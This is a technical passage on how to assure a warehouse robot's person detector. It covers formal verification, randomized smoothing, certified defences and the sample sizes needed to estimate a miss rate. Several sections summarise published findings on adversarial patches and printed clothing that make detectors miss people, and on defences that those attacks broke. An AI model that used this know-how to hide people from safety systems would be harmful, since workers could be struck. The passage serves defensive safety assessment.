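A counterexample is most useful during design, when developers can still add it to the training data or choose a network that is easier to verify. Architecture strongly affects how hard a network is to verify. ISO/IEC describes exact Boolean models for binarized networks, whose values are mostly limited to two, and calls the self-attention layers of transformers the hardest parts to verify.

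### How large a network the tools can handle

ISO/IEC acknowledges problems of scale but maintains that formal methods apply to all types of neural network. The annual VNN-COMP competition tests formal verification tools in practice, running each one on rented machines of equal cost with a time limit for each question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track of the latest edition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions and an average time limit of about 140 seconds per question.

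The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is a real achievement but gives little evidence about person detectors, because benchmark proposers choose networks and perturbations that tools have some hope of handling within a total of about six hours. One well-known benchmark, on aircraft collision avoidance, uses networks with 300 neurons and five inputs.

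Only one benchmark in the main track, with 72 of the 3,373 questions, tests an object detector. The detector is YOLOv2 with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. It takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels and returns five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in total. At least one box must still report the same object with enough confidence under every perturbation within a limit. This is close to D(x′) = 1, although the published description does not state the size of the perturbations. The time budget averages five minutes per question. The benchmark moved from the extended track in 2025 to the main track in 2026 because more teams voted for it.

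Many ready-made real-time detectors take images of 640 by 640 pixels, or about 1.2 million numbers per image. This is about 151 times the 8,112 numbers in the benchmark's 52 by 52 pixel images. At the benchmark's size, a standing worker 10 metres away would be only a few pixels high.

The results for image classifiers show what happens even at small sizes. Kaulen used α,β-CROWN on six networks that he had trained with methods that make proofs easier, with 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the six were:

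| Images | Largest change per colour value | Correct | Correct with proof | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 2 of 255 steps | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 of 255 steps | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 steps | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 of 255 steps | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The wider network is more accurate than the narrower one on ordinary images, but the tool can prove less about it. Over all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ended without an answer. Those attempts alone would take almost five weeks if run one after another. Training for larger perturbations also reduces accuracy. The network trained for perturbations of 8 steps misclassifies more than 40% of unperturbed images, an error rate too high for a protective stop.

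The perturbations are also small. A change of two steps out of 255 in a pixel's value is barely visible, whereas a lamp failure that cuts the light to a tenth would take a pixel from 120 to 12 at the same exposure, a change of 108 steps. For camera movement, a benchmark based on indoor robot scenes uses radii such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which the invented robot covers in 7 microseconds.

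The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of parameters. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters, far more than many detectors have. Some of its questions involve changing only one pixel, which leaves most neurons in the same case, so there is little to search. Transformers are hard to verify even when they are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark whose two vision transformers have only two or three layers, classify about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly and are tested against changes of 1 step out of 255.

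A builder can get more out of the tools by describing the perturbation with fewer numbers. If a lamp failure dims the toy detector's inputs by a common factor a, they become 0.6a and 0.4a, and the score becomes

a − 0.2a − 0.5 = 0.8a − 0.5.

The toy detector therefore reports the person at every brightness above 62.5 percent. At that limit, x1 has fallen by 0.225, well beyond the safe radius of 0.15. The proof can extend this far because it leaves out changes that a lamp cannot cause. The same method works for a real detector if the builder adds a dimming step in front of it and varies only a, but the proof then covers only idealised dimming.

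### Errors in the tools

An assessor who accepts a proof also relies on the software that produced it. In VNN-COMP 2026, NeuralSAT finished fourth with 2,637 solved questions, but 94 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one for the winner. Some participating methods do not claim to give proofs. SobolBox, for example, can report that a requirement holds after only sampling the inputs, and its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound.

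Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved questions. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write it over about two months. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it, but it would be hard to show that such a program came from the disciplined development process expected in functional safety.

The builder can reduce this risk by running two independently developed tools and testing each on questions with known answers. The competition has such benchmarks, including networks in which the designers hid counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require tools to output a proof that another program can check.

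### Proofs about boxes

The requirement in the YOLO benchmark concerns confidence and object type. A protective stop also needs the box to be in the right place.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) extends interval bounds to the overlap between a reported box and the true one. The researchers, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested the method on finding runways during a landing approach and on handwritten digits. They report that it is more accurate than a plain interval calculation.

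The plain calculation loses precision for the same reason as in the toy detector. Take the earlier example of a box 680 pixels high, and suppose a verifier has shown that only its lower edge can be wrong, by up to 100 pixels. The worst IoU is then 0.85. The plain calculation treats the overlap and the area of the reported box as independent, so it combines the smallest overlap, 580, with the largest box, 680, and gets 580 / (680 + 680 − 580), or 0.74. If the requirement is 0.8, this bound is too low to show that the detector meets it, although it does.

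*COMMIT* (2024) proves a similar theorem for three-dimensional boxes in systems that combine several sensors. The theorem divides the smallest possible shared volume by the largest possible combined volume, which is safe but can be pessimistic, because there may be no single box that produces both extremes.

For the invented robot, a limit on how far the lower edge of the box may move is easier to verify. The feet of a worker 2 metres away are 400 pixels below the horizon and the stopping zone ends 320 pixels below it, so the edge may move up by at most 80 pixels. Existing tools can verify a limit on a single coordinate directly if the detector outputs that coordinate.

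### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it works regardless of the number of layers. This lets it scale to large networks, but its guarantees are probabilistic.

The robot makes many copies of each camera frame, adds different random noise to each copy and runs the detector on all of them. It stops if more than half of the copies call for a stop. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every colour value, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy calls for a stop. If p is above one half, then no change to the frame smaller than

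R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the majority against stopping, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

This is because a change to the frame only shifts the bell curve of the noise. The shifted curve overlaps heavily with the original if the length r of the shift is small compared with σ, so whatever the detector does, the shift can lower p no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This limit equals one half exactly when r = R.

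Nobody knows p exactly, so the builder estimates it from samples. If all n noisy copies call for a stop, then with 99.9 percent confidence p is at least 0.001 to the power 1/n:

| Noisy copies, all calling for a stop | p is at least | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

A thousand times as many copies make the radius only two and a half times larger. The robot must also run the detector on many copies of each frame, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the original detector. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 1,000 copies take 10 seconds, and the robot travels 15 metres in that time. It could vote with ten copies instead, but an attacker who pushes p down to 0.6 would then defeat the vote in more than a third of the frames.

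The radius is small relative to a camera image. If σ is a quarter of the full brightness range, which is already heavy noise, and 1,000 copies agree, the radius is about 0.62 of the range. Spread evenly over a 640 by 640 colour image, this is 0.14 of one brightness step per value. A builder can raise σ somewhat for larger images, which tolerate heavier noise because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. But the noise also hides distant or partly covered workers, and the protective stop must work for them too.

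To smooth a box coordinate such as the lower edge, the robot can take the median over the noisy copies. If the image then changes by a length of σ, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the positions in the noisy copies of the original image. If at least 84 percent of those copies place the worker's feet 320 or more pixels below the horizon, the robot still stops under any such change. But a detector returns a list of boxes whose number and order vary from copy to copy, so the builder also needs a reliable rule for matching them. Voting on the stop decision avoids the need for matching.

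Some VNN-COMP tools give another kind of probabilistic guarantee. Ladner and colleagues describe methods based on conformal prediction, which derive bounds from sampled inputs and scale to larger networks. A guarantee that 99.9 percent of randomly drawn perturbations are harmless does not rule out a harmful one that an attacker could find by searching. In randomized smoothing, by contrast, the chance of error lies in the estimate of p. If that estimate is right, the guarantee holds for every change within the radius.

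### What a proof covers

A local proof covers one image and a specified set of changes to it. Suppose the builder proves for 1,000 recorded frames that no change of up to 2 steps per colour value makes the detector miss the worker. One frame later the robot has moved 15 centimetres, and many colour values near the edges of racks and people have changed by far more than 2 steps, so the proof for one frame does not normally cover the next. The 1,000 results are a sample, and the share of frames with a proof can be generalised to the warehouse only if the frames represent it.

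The proof also holds only for the stated kind of change. A limit of 2 steps per pixel value does not cover a printed patch, which can change a small area by as much as its colours allow. Proofs against patches therefore start from a different set of inputs.

The proof covers only the analysed model. The YOLO benchmark's requirement applies to the network's raw output. In many detectors, ordinary software then removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so a box proven to exist in the raw output may be missing from the final list. If the remaining box ends at a worker's waist, the robot overestimates how far away he is. The builder has to include the removal step in the proof or argue separately that it cannot cause a person to be missed.

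Many tools reason about exact real numbers, but processors round. Ladner and colleagues describe how this could make two tools in the competition disagree about a borderline case, because the same network gave slightly different outputs in different software. In 2026 the organisers therefore fixed the software versions and processor type used to check counterexamples. They also accepted a counterexample without penalty if its output missed the required limit by no more than 0.0001, but did not let such a counterexample overrule another tool's proof.

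A proof that is correct for the model analysed may not hold once the robot's processor rounds the model's values. In the toy detector, the lowest score under a variation of 0.14 is provably 0.02. Suppose the processor rounds h1 and h2 to the nearest multiple of 0.05, which is deliberately coarse. The input (0.6, 0.26) gives h1 = 0.86, which rounds to 0.85, and h2 = 0.34, which rounds to 0.35. The score is then exactly 0, so the detector does not report the person.

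Each rounding error is at most 0.025, so the two together can lower the score by at most 0.05. If the builder proves that the score stays above this margin of 0.05, the conclusion still holds after rounding, but the safe radius shrinks from 0.15 to 0.125. It is harder to calculate how rounding errors build up through the layers of a large network. The developers of PyRAT, a competing tool, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but this does not cover a robot whose chip uses a different number format. The builder can instead analyse the converted network and compare the compiled program's outputs with the model's on a large set of images.

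## Assessing resistance to adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a printed or worn pattern computed to make a network give a wrong output. A proof that covers changes of a few brightness steps per colour value does not cover a patch printed on a jacket. The adversarial objection depends on the assumption that a patch can reliably make the detector miss a person. Several research groups have tested this with real people and cameras.

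### What physical tests have found

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) with the first printable patch that hid people from a detector. That patch is weak by current standards. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested it on rendered images of a person in street scenes. The detector YOLOv5 missed the person in 12.6 percent of the images with the 2019 patch, and in 12.8 percent with random, unoptimised camouflage. A builder who tests only with the 2019 patch can therefore get a reassuring result that is very weak evidence of resistance to adversarial patches.

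Newer attacks cover a whole shirt and pair of trousers. Wang and colleagues computed a camouflage that made YOLOv5 miss the person in 97.5 percent of rendered images. They then had the clothes made and filmed people wearing them indoors and outdoors. The detector missed the wearer more than 90 percent of the time from most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

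The results for different distances come from rendered images only. The miss rate was 95.9 percent at 3 metres, 93.0 percent at 6 metres and 60.8 percent at 9 metres. Random camouflage alone produced a miss rate of 32.2 percent at 9 metres, so part of the 60.8 percent reflects the detector's poor performance on small people in images 416 pixels wide.

An attacker does not need to know which network the robot uses. In the same study, clothes designed to fool YOLOv8 also hid the person from YOLOv5 in 75.8 percent of rendered images, from YOLO26 (a 2026 model) in 63.2 percent, and from FCOS (a detector of a different design) in 97.2 percent.

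Zhang and colleagues tested printed clothes on two people, who turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. They counted a miss when the detector, Faster R-CNN, reported no person box with a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5. It missed the wearer in 96 percent of the frames. When the wearer faced the camera or walked away from it, the average miss rate over all distances was 99 percent. The clothes worked less well from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

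Smaller patches can also work. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), the researchers fixed an A4 sheet to a pedestrian's chest and filmed him from an approaching car. With blank paper, the detector was more than 90 percent confident in detecting him, and with the printed patch it failed completely. The study also compares attacks by how long the person stays undetected, which is closer to the quantity used in a braking calculation than the share of frames in which the detector misses him.

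The danger a patch poses depends on the distance at which it works. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest effect head-on at 1 to 1.5 metres, and a weaker but still usable effect at 30 degrees to either side. The hypothetical robot needs 1.575 metres to stop. If a patch works only within 1.5 metres, the detector still reports the worker at the edge of the 2.5-metre stopping zone, and the robot brakes before the patch takes effect. A patch that works only beyond 6 metres is also harmless. The dangerous range is between about 1.6 and 2.5 metres, and few published tests report results for it separately.

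The studies have other limits. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the patches appear on a flat screen to make the comparison repeatable, but a screen does not crease like a shirt. The percentages Zhang and colleagues report for their physical tests are all whole multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test set of 128 frames from two tall young people. The research shows that current detectors of several designs are vulnerable to patches, but most of it concerns surveillance cameras and cars, so the builder still has to test the robot's own detector and camera.

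### From missed frames to collisions

These studies mostly count frames. *VFACamou* (2026) tested printed camouflage outdoors in several poses and at several distances, and defines success as the share of frames in which the detector misses the person. The hypothetical robot, however, hits a worker only if the detector misses him in seven consecutive frames.

Zhang and colleagues designed clothes to beat several defences, and the lowest miss rate for any defended detector against them was roughly 65 percent. If a detector missed a worker in patterned clothes in 65 percent of frames, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing the worker in seven consecutive frames would be 0.65⁷, or about 5 percent. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real chance is probably higher, and it can be as high as 65 percent.

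Even 5 percent leaves very little room. Let w be the share of encounters in which somebody wears such clothes. The permitted miss rate is 10⁻⁷, so even if the detector made no other mistakes,

w < 10⁻⁷ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁶,

or one encounter in 500,000. At ten encounters an hour, that is one in about 5.7 years of continuous running. For an undefended detector that misses 96 percent of frames, the same calculation gives a 75 percent chance of seven consecutive misses and allows one such encounter in about 86 years. A builder can estimate w for ordinary clothes by looking at what people wear, but the w of a hostile person depends on that person's intentions.

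### What TR 5469 asks for

Clause 8.5 of TR 5469 divides hostile inputs into two kinds. The first kind breaks the software, for example by overflowing a memory buffer. For these inputs, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition refers builders to general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISA/IEC 62443. The second kind, such as a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, makes the model compute a wrong answer while the software runs as designed, and the standards for non-AI systems are not enough against it. Running the network on the robot without an internet connection does not remove this threat, because the attack reaches the model through the camera.

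Under the clause, the builder evaluates the net effect of an attack on functional safety before deciding whether a countermeasure is appropriate and how strong it should be. The evaluation covers how the model is deployed, including the camera and the image processing in front of the network, and who the possible attackers and victims are. The builder of the invented robot would therefore check whether a patch still works under the real camera's blur and exposure, and whether anything else would stop the robot, before buying a patch filter.

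TR 5469 lists possible countermeasures, including adversarial training, networks that clean up suspicious inputs, random changes to the image, and combinations of several models. It also reports that two of the clean-up methods have failed in published tests and that combining different models does not always help. A builder who relies on transforming the input has to test that defence against attacks designed to survive such transformations.

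Two notes in clause 8.5 state that the properties that protect against hostile inputs are "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety. The notes do not explain why, and leave the matter to a higher level of the system assessment. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that finds and removes image areas that look like patches. With people in clothes that had a harmless random pattern, it reduced the detector's average precision from 89 to 48 percent. In a warehouse, such a defence could make the detector miss a worker in a checked shirt whom it would otherwise have found.

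The conflict does not always occur, so "contradictory" is too strong as a general statement. An adversarially trained detector in the same comparison scored 94 percent on the random pattern, better than the unprotected one. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that it is worse at finding small, distant people, so the builder should repeat the clean and perturbed tests whenever a defence changes. A defence that stops the robot at any suspicious pattern has its own drawback, since anyone with a poster could halt the fleet.

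### When the victim is also the attacker

Clause 8.5.3 lets a builder omit protection in some cases if "the only possible victims coincide with possible attackers". A picker who is tired of robots stopping in front of him might wear a printed shirt so that they drive on. If a robot then hits him, he has caused his own injury, and the exemption seems to apply.

The exemption applies only if the wearer knows what the shirt does and is the only person the robot can hurt. A worker who bought the shirt for its colours is a victim, not an attacker. Even when the exemption applies, it concerns only protection against attacks, and other duties remain. Wearing the shirt to keep the robots moving defeats a safety device, and ISO 13849-1 requires designers to reduce the motive for doing that. For this robot, that might mean planning routes so that it stops less often.

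Others are in danger as soon as the pattern affects more than its wearer:

- The picker stands in front of a colleague who is kneeling at the bottom shelf. The robot does not stop for the picker, and the camera cannot see the colleague behind him.
- Somebody wraps a pallet in printed film. Patches need not be on a person to hide him. Research on defences distinguishes patches over the victim, close to the victim and far away.
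- The robot hits the picker and its load falls on somebody in the next aisle.

The exemption's wording is also a problem in shared workplaces. In a warehouse with 30 workers, any of them could bring in a hostile pattern and any of them could be hit. The possible victims are then also the possible attackers, so a literal reading would allow the builder to omit protection even though one worker could injure another. The exemption makes sense only if it is applied to each attack separately and covers only attacks that can hurt nobody but the person presenting the pattern. A shared warehouse will rarely meet this condition, but a fenced area that only one trained technician enters might.

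*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, like similar studies, assumes an attacker who wears the patch to avoid surveillance. This assumption can mislead in a warehouse, where a worker in front of a moving robot almost never wants the system to miss him. Workers are therefore less likely to wear such patches deliberately, and the main concerns are accidental patterns and attacks on other people.

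### Deliberate attack in the vehicle documents

ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, but not by deliberate attack. The weakness that an adversarial patch exploits can produce insufficient outputs even without an attack.

Carmakers analyse attacks under a companion standard, ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. In its threat analysis, the developer lists threat scenarios and rates the harm each could cause, including harm to people, and how feasible the attack is. One way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Computing a new pattern takes expertise, but an attacker can wear somebody else's without any. The transfer results above also mean that the attacker needs to know less about the product. Once clothes with such patterns are on sale, a developer who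 rates the attack by the effort of designing a pattern will therefore underestimate its feasibility.

UL 4600 covers physical attacks, so a builder who follows it has to address patches in the safety case, either with test evidence or with an argument that the site keeps them out. The builder also has to choose and justify the patch size and the acceptable miss rate.

IEC 62443 is the usual security series for industrial equipment, and one of those TR 5469 refers to for ordinary attacks. Its basic requirements cover matters such as user identification, data integrity and restricted data flow. A shirt printed with an adversarial patch violates none of them, because the camera is genuine and its image of the shirt is accurate and unaltered. A robot can therefore meet such a standard and still drive into the person wearing the shirt.

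### Why proofs about small changes do not cover a patch

The usual limit on how much each colour value may change does not cover adversarial patches, which change only a small share of the values but can change them completely. In a 640 by 640 colour image, a patch covering 5 percent of the area contains 20,480 pixels, so 61,440 colour values can each take any value in their range while the rest of the image stays the same.

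The toy detector from the discussion of formal methods shows the difference. Its inputs are 0.6 and 0.4, and a proof guarantees that it reports the person if each input changes by less than 0.15. Now let a dark patch cover only the second input and reduce it to 0.2:

h1 = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8
h2 = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4
score = 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1

The detector misses the person. The proof is still correct, but this input lies outside the set it covers.

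Randomized smoothing has the same problem. With 1,000 heavily noised copies of the image, the safe radius was about 0.62 times the brightness range, measured as Euclidean distance. A patch that moves 61,440 values from one end of the range to the other makes a change of length √61,440, or about 248 times the range, which is about 400 times the safe radius.

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, make the same criticism of the usual limits. An attacker in the physical world could change every pixel only by altering everything in the camera's view or getting into the system itself. They propose a proof method for patches that divides the image into small groups of pixels and lets the attacker change a fixed number of groups. The calculation includes the patch's position, so the tool does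 not have to check every position separately.

The method proved that a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits, was robust on 91 of 100 test images. For a network with three layers of 100 neurons, the figure was 69. Each patch covered only four of 784 pixels, and in the 91 percent result the Euclidean length of the total change was at most 0.1 of the brightness range. If all four pixels change equally, each changes by only 0.05. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested larger images or modern networks, and that their fixed grid may not match the shape of real patches. The method handles the unknown position of a patch well, but these tests are far from showing robustness to a patch printed on a shirt.

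### Writing a patch as a domain

ISO/IEC 24029-2 could in principle cover adversarial patches. In the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC describes robustness specifications as covering conditions that change "naturally or adversarially". The draft's introductory question, whether changing one arbitrary pixel can change a label, concerns a one-pixel patch.

For larger patches, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, define a suitable set. Let r be a mask that is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, let R be the set of permitted masks, and let p be any image at all. The domain consists of all images

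x′ = r · x + (1 − r) · p, for every r in R and every p,

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. This is a bounded domain in the draft's sense because it is finite. A square patch with sides of 143 pixels covers about 5 percent of a 640 by 640 image and fits in 248,004 positions. Such a patch has 61,347 colour values, so for each position there are 256⁶¹³⁴⁷ possible contents, a number with about 148,000 digits.

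The builder also has to bound the attributes, and the patch's physical size matters more than its share of the image. With the invented robot's focal length of 800 pixels, a printed patch of 30 by 40 centimetres fills 96 by 128 pixels at 2.5 metres, or 3 percent of a 640 by 640 image. At 1.6 metres it fills 150 by 200 pixels, or 7.3 percent. The domain should therefore use the patch's size in pixels at the shortest distance at which detection can still prevent a collision. It also has to exclude patches that hide the worker completely, because nobody could detect him.

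Under the draft, training data should be representative of the data expected in use, but a sample of clothing cannot represent adversarial patterns that have not been computed yet. This matters little for a proof, which covers every pattern in the set, typical or not. The main obstacle is computing power. When more than 61,000 inputs can vary over their whole range, a tool's bounds become very loose, so for a large detector the likely results are a counterexample or no answer. A builder can therefore write the domain correctly under ISO/IEC 24029-2 and still be unable to prove that the detector is robust over it.

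### Defences that tests have broken

Most published defences come without a proof. Zhang and colleagues tested nine of them on real clothes. They designed one set of clothes against the unprotected detector only. They designed another against three versions together: the unprotected detector, an adversarially trained one, and one that limits unusually strong internal signals. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer:

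| Defence | Clothes designed against the unprotected detector | Clothes designed against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| Limiting strong internal signals (FNC) | 95% | 98% |
| Smoothing areas with sharp detail (LGS) | 28% | 83% |
| Masking areas with unusually dense information (IDBD) | 25% | 70% |
| Finding and removing patches (SAC) | 96% | 96% |
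| Filtering signals in suspicious areas (APE) | 92% | 95% |
| Adding a trained frame around the image (UDF) | 73% | 81% |
| Painting over high-entropy areas (Jedi) | 79% | 88% |
| Detecting patches with a second network (NAPGuard) | 96% | 96% |

Adversarial training looked successful in the first column of results, where it reduced the miss rate from 96 to 5 percent, because those clothes were designed for a different detector. Clothes designed against the trained detector raised the miss rate to 77 percent. Seven of the nine defences were not used to design the combined clothes, which still beat them.

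Patch size matters too. In a simulation with square patches, limiting strong signals helped against patches of the original size, but not against patches one and a half times as large that were designed to defeat this defence.

An assessor who sees a low miss rate in a patch test should ask whether the testers computed the pattern against the complete detector, including its defences, how large the pattern was, and whether a person wore it. If the testers used a bought or downloaded pattern, the result shows only how the detector performs against that pattern.

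### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within a stated limit can defeat it on a given image. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gave the first such guarantee for object detectors against patches that hide objects. It measures success by certified recall, the share of labelled objects for which the proof holds.

*ObjectSeeker* improved on this by drawing lines across the image, covering everything on one side of a line and running an ordinary detector on the rest. If the line does not cross the patch, one side contains no patch, and the detector may still find the person there. The defence merges the boxes from all these detector runs. It works without information about the patch's size or position, but the proof needs a stated limit on both because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, nobody can certify against an attacker with unlimited means.

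They tested it with one square patch covering 1 percent of the image. The certified recall depends heavily on where the patch is:

| Detector and test images | Patch far from the object | Patch close to the object | Patch over the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, VOC | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

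VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs of many kinds of object. The researchers set the detectors to find 80 percent of the VOC objects and 60 percent of the COCO objects without a patch, so with a patch over the object, the proof fails for most of the objects that the detector normally finds. If the defence does not have to identify the type of object correctly, the figures for a patch over the object rise to between 14 and 27 percent. Where the proof fails, the builder has no guarantee, though an attack may not exist.

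After four years, *ObjectSeeker* still appears to have the best published certified recall for object detectors. Later work has concentrated on networks that label whole images, and a guarantee about a label does not cover the location of a worker in the aisle. For example, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certification to images that the network mislabels.

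The figures in the table also overstate what a protective stop would gain:

- **The patch is small.** At 2.5 metres, 1 percent of a 640 by 640 image is a 20-centimetre square for the invented robot's camera. An A4 sheet is larger, and printed clothes leave little more than the head and hands uncovered.
- **Any overlap counts.** A box around the worker's head and shoulders passes. The invented robot estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box, and an edge at the height of its camera would place the worker infinitely far away.
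- **It takes many runs.** The standard setting uses 30 lines, so the detector has to process at least 60 half-covered images per frame. At 10 milliseconds each, this takes 0.6 seconds, during which the robot travels 90 centimetres, unless it has hardware that can process many images at once.

A protective stop might not require a complete bounding box. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the right answer despite the patch, from certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. A warning is enough for a robot because the robot can stop, but false warnings are frequent. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, *DetectorGuard*, a warning-based defense, raised a false alarm on 1.4 to 5.2 percent of ordinary images. At ten frames per second, this would stop the robot every two to seven seconds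 on average if frames were independent.

### A safety matter or a security matter

Some engineers would leave adversarial patches to the security team, because safety standards work with failure frequencies and a builder cannot measure how often someone will attack. A person who wants to injure a colleague in a warehouse also has easier ways to do it, such as taping over the robot's camera, and the usual protections are supervision and access control. The standards partly support this division, since ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security and TR 5469 does not cover the control of malevolent action.

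One argument for treating patches as a safety matter is that TR 5469 aims for functional safety "even in the presence of an AI-specific security threat". The hazard is a collision, whatever the motive for wearing a shirt printed with a patch. The EU's Machinery Regulation covers malicious attempts that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, and patch attacks are hard to call unforeseeable after years of published experiments. Security measures can also do little to stop them, since the attacker never touches the robot or its network.

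The strongest reason not to leave all patterns to the security team is that a pattern can cause missed detections without an attacker. Clause 8.5 mentions naturally occurring adversarial examples, as well as system noise and hardware failures that can shift a model's output considerably. In rendered tests by Wang and colleagues, YOLOv5 missed one in eight people wearing random camouflage. A fashion print can lie anywhere between plain work clothes and a computed pattern, and if a builder leaves all patterns to the security team, nobody checks the accidental ones.

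Security specialists are still better placed to judge who might attack and how. The builder of the invented robot could divide the work by where the pattern comes from:

| Origin of the pattern | Who deals with it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing that happens to confuse the detector | Safety team | Miss rate on the clothes people wear at the site, including visitors' |
| A worker who wants the robots to keep moving | Safety team, as foreseeable misuse | Fewer needless stops, clothing rules, trials with known patterns |
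| Someone who wants to cause harm | Security team for the likelihood, safety team for the consequences | Threat analysis, site access rules, and trials with a pattern computed against this detector |

For the last row, neither team can justify a frequency low enough for PL d, so the safety team should assume that the pattern is present and that the detector misses the wearer. Something other than the detector then has to trigger the protective stop, such as a distance sensor that does not depend on what a shirt looks like.

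## Estimating the miss rate and allowing for distribution shift

The builder can sample ordinary encounters, count the misses and calculate an upper bound on the miss rate, but cannot predict how often someone will wear an adversarial pattern.

### What TR 5469 says about sample size

Under clause 9.4.3 of TR 5469, the builder repeats the final on-site test of a stopping function often enough to show that the relevant parameters stay within their limits. For a perception function that detects people, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition instead recommends a large test database, whose size and coverage follow from target failure rates and confidence intervals. Under clause 9.5, the builder derives the acceptable failure rate from the goal for the whole system and justifies it.

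According to clause 10.2.5, such a test gives a confidence interval for the error rate on a given distribution of inputs, not a hard upper bound. The key assumption is that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in operation. TR 5469 allows this kind of evidence in the justification for both class II and class III AI. This is surprising for class III because, according to the report's own table, no adequate set of methods was known for that class.

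None of these clauses contains a formula for the sample size.

### Thirty million encounters

At 10 encounters an hour, PL d allows the invented robot 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter if every miss is dangerous. Suppose the encounters are independent and the detector's miss rate is p. The chance of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The builder wants n to be so large that a detector at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean result:

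(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million.

If the detector then misses nobody, the builder can claim a miss rate below 10⁻⁷ with 95 percent confidence. One robot would need 3 million hours, or about 342 years, to encounter that many people. Fifty robots running day and night would need almost seven years.

Misses during the test, or a stricter confidence level, make it longer. The table gives the required number of encounters in millions:

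| Misses in the test | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 38.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 84.1 |

A detector that only just meets the limit, with a true miss rate of 10⁻⁷, averages three misses in 30 million encounters and has a 5 percent chance of passing this test, which requires no misses. With a true rate of 10⁻⁸, the chance of passing is 74 percent. The builder therefore needs a detector at least ten times better than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

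The limit also covers random failures in the camera, the logic and the brakes. If these account for 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the permitted 10⁻⁶ per hour, the detector may miss only 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the people it encounters, and the test grows to 50 million encounters.

A designer who uses the ISO 13849-1 method to select the required performance level has already considered whether people can avoid the hazard. Discounting misses because most workers would step aside before a collision would count avoidance twice.

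Estimating the miss rate also requires confirming that a person was present in each encounter. If a labeller needs ten seconds per encounter, 30 million encounters take about 83,000 hours. A laser scanner on the test robots could flag most of them automatically.

### Does an hourly limit apply to systematic misses?

Safety engineers disagree about whether a limit meant for random hardware failures makes sense for a detector's misses, which are systematic.

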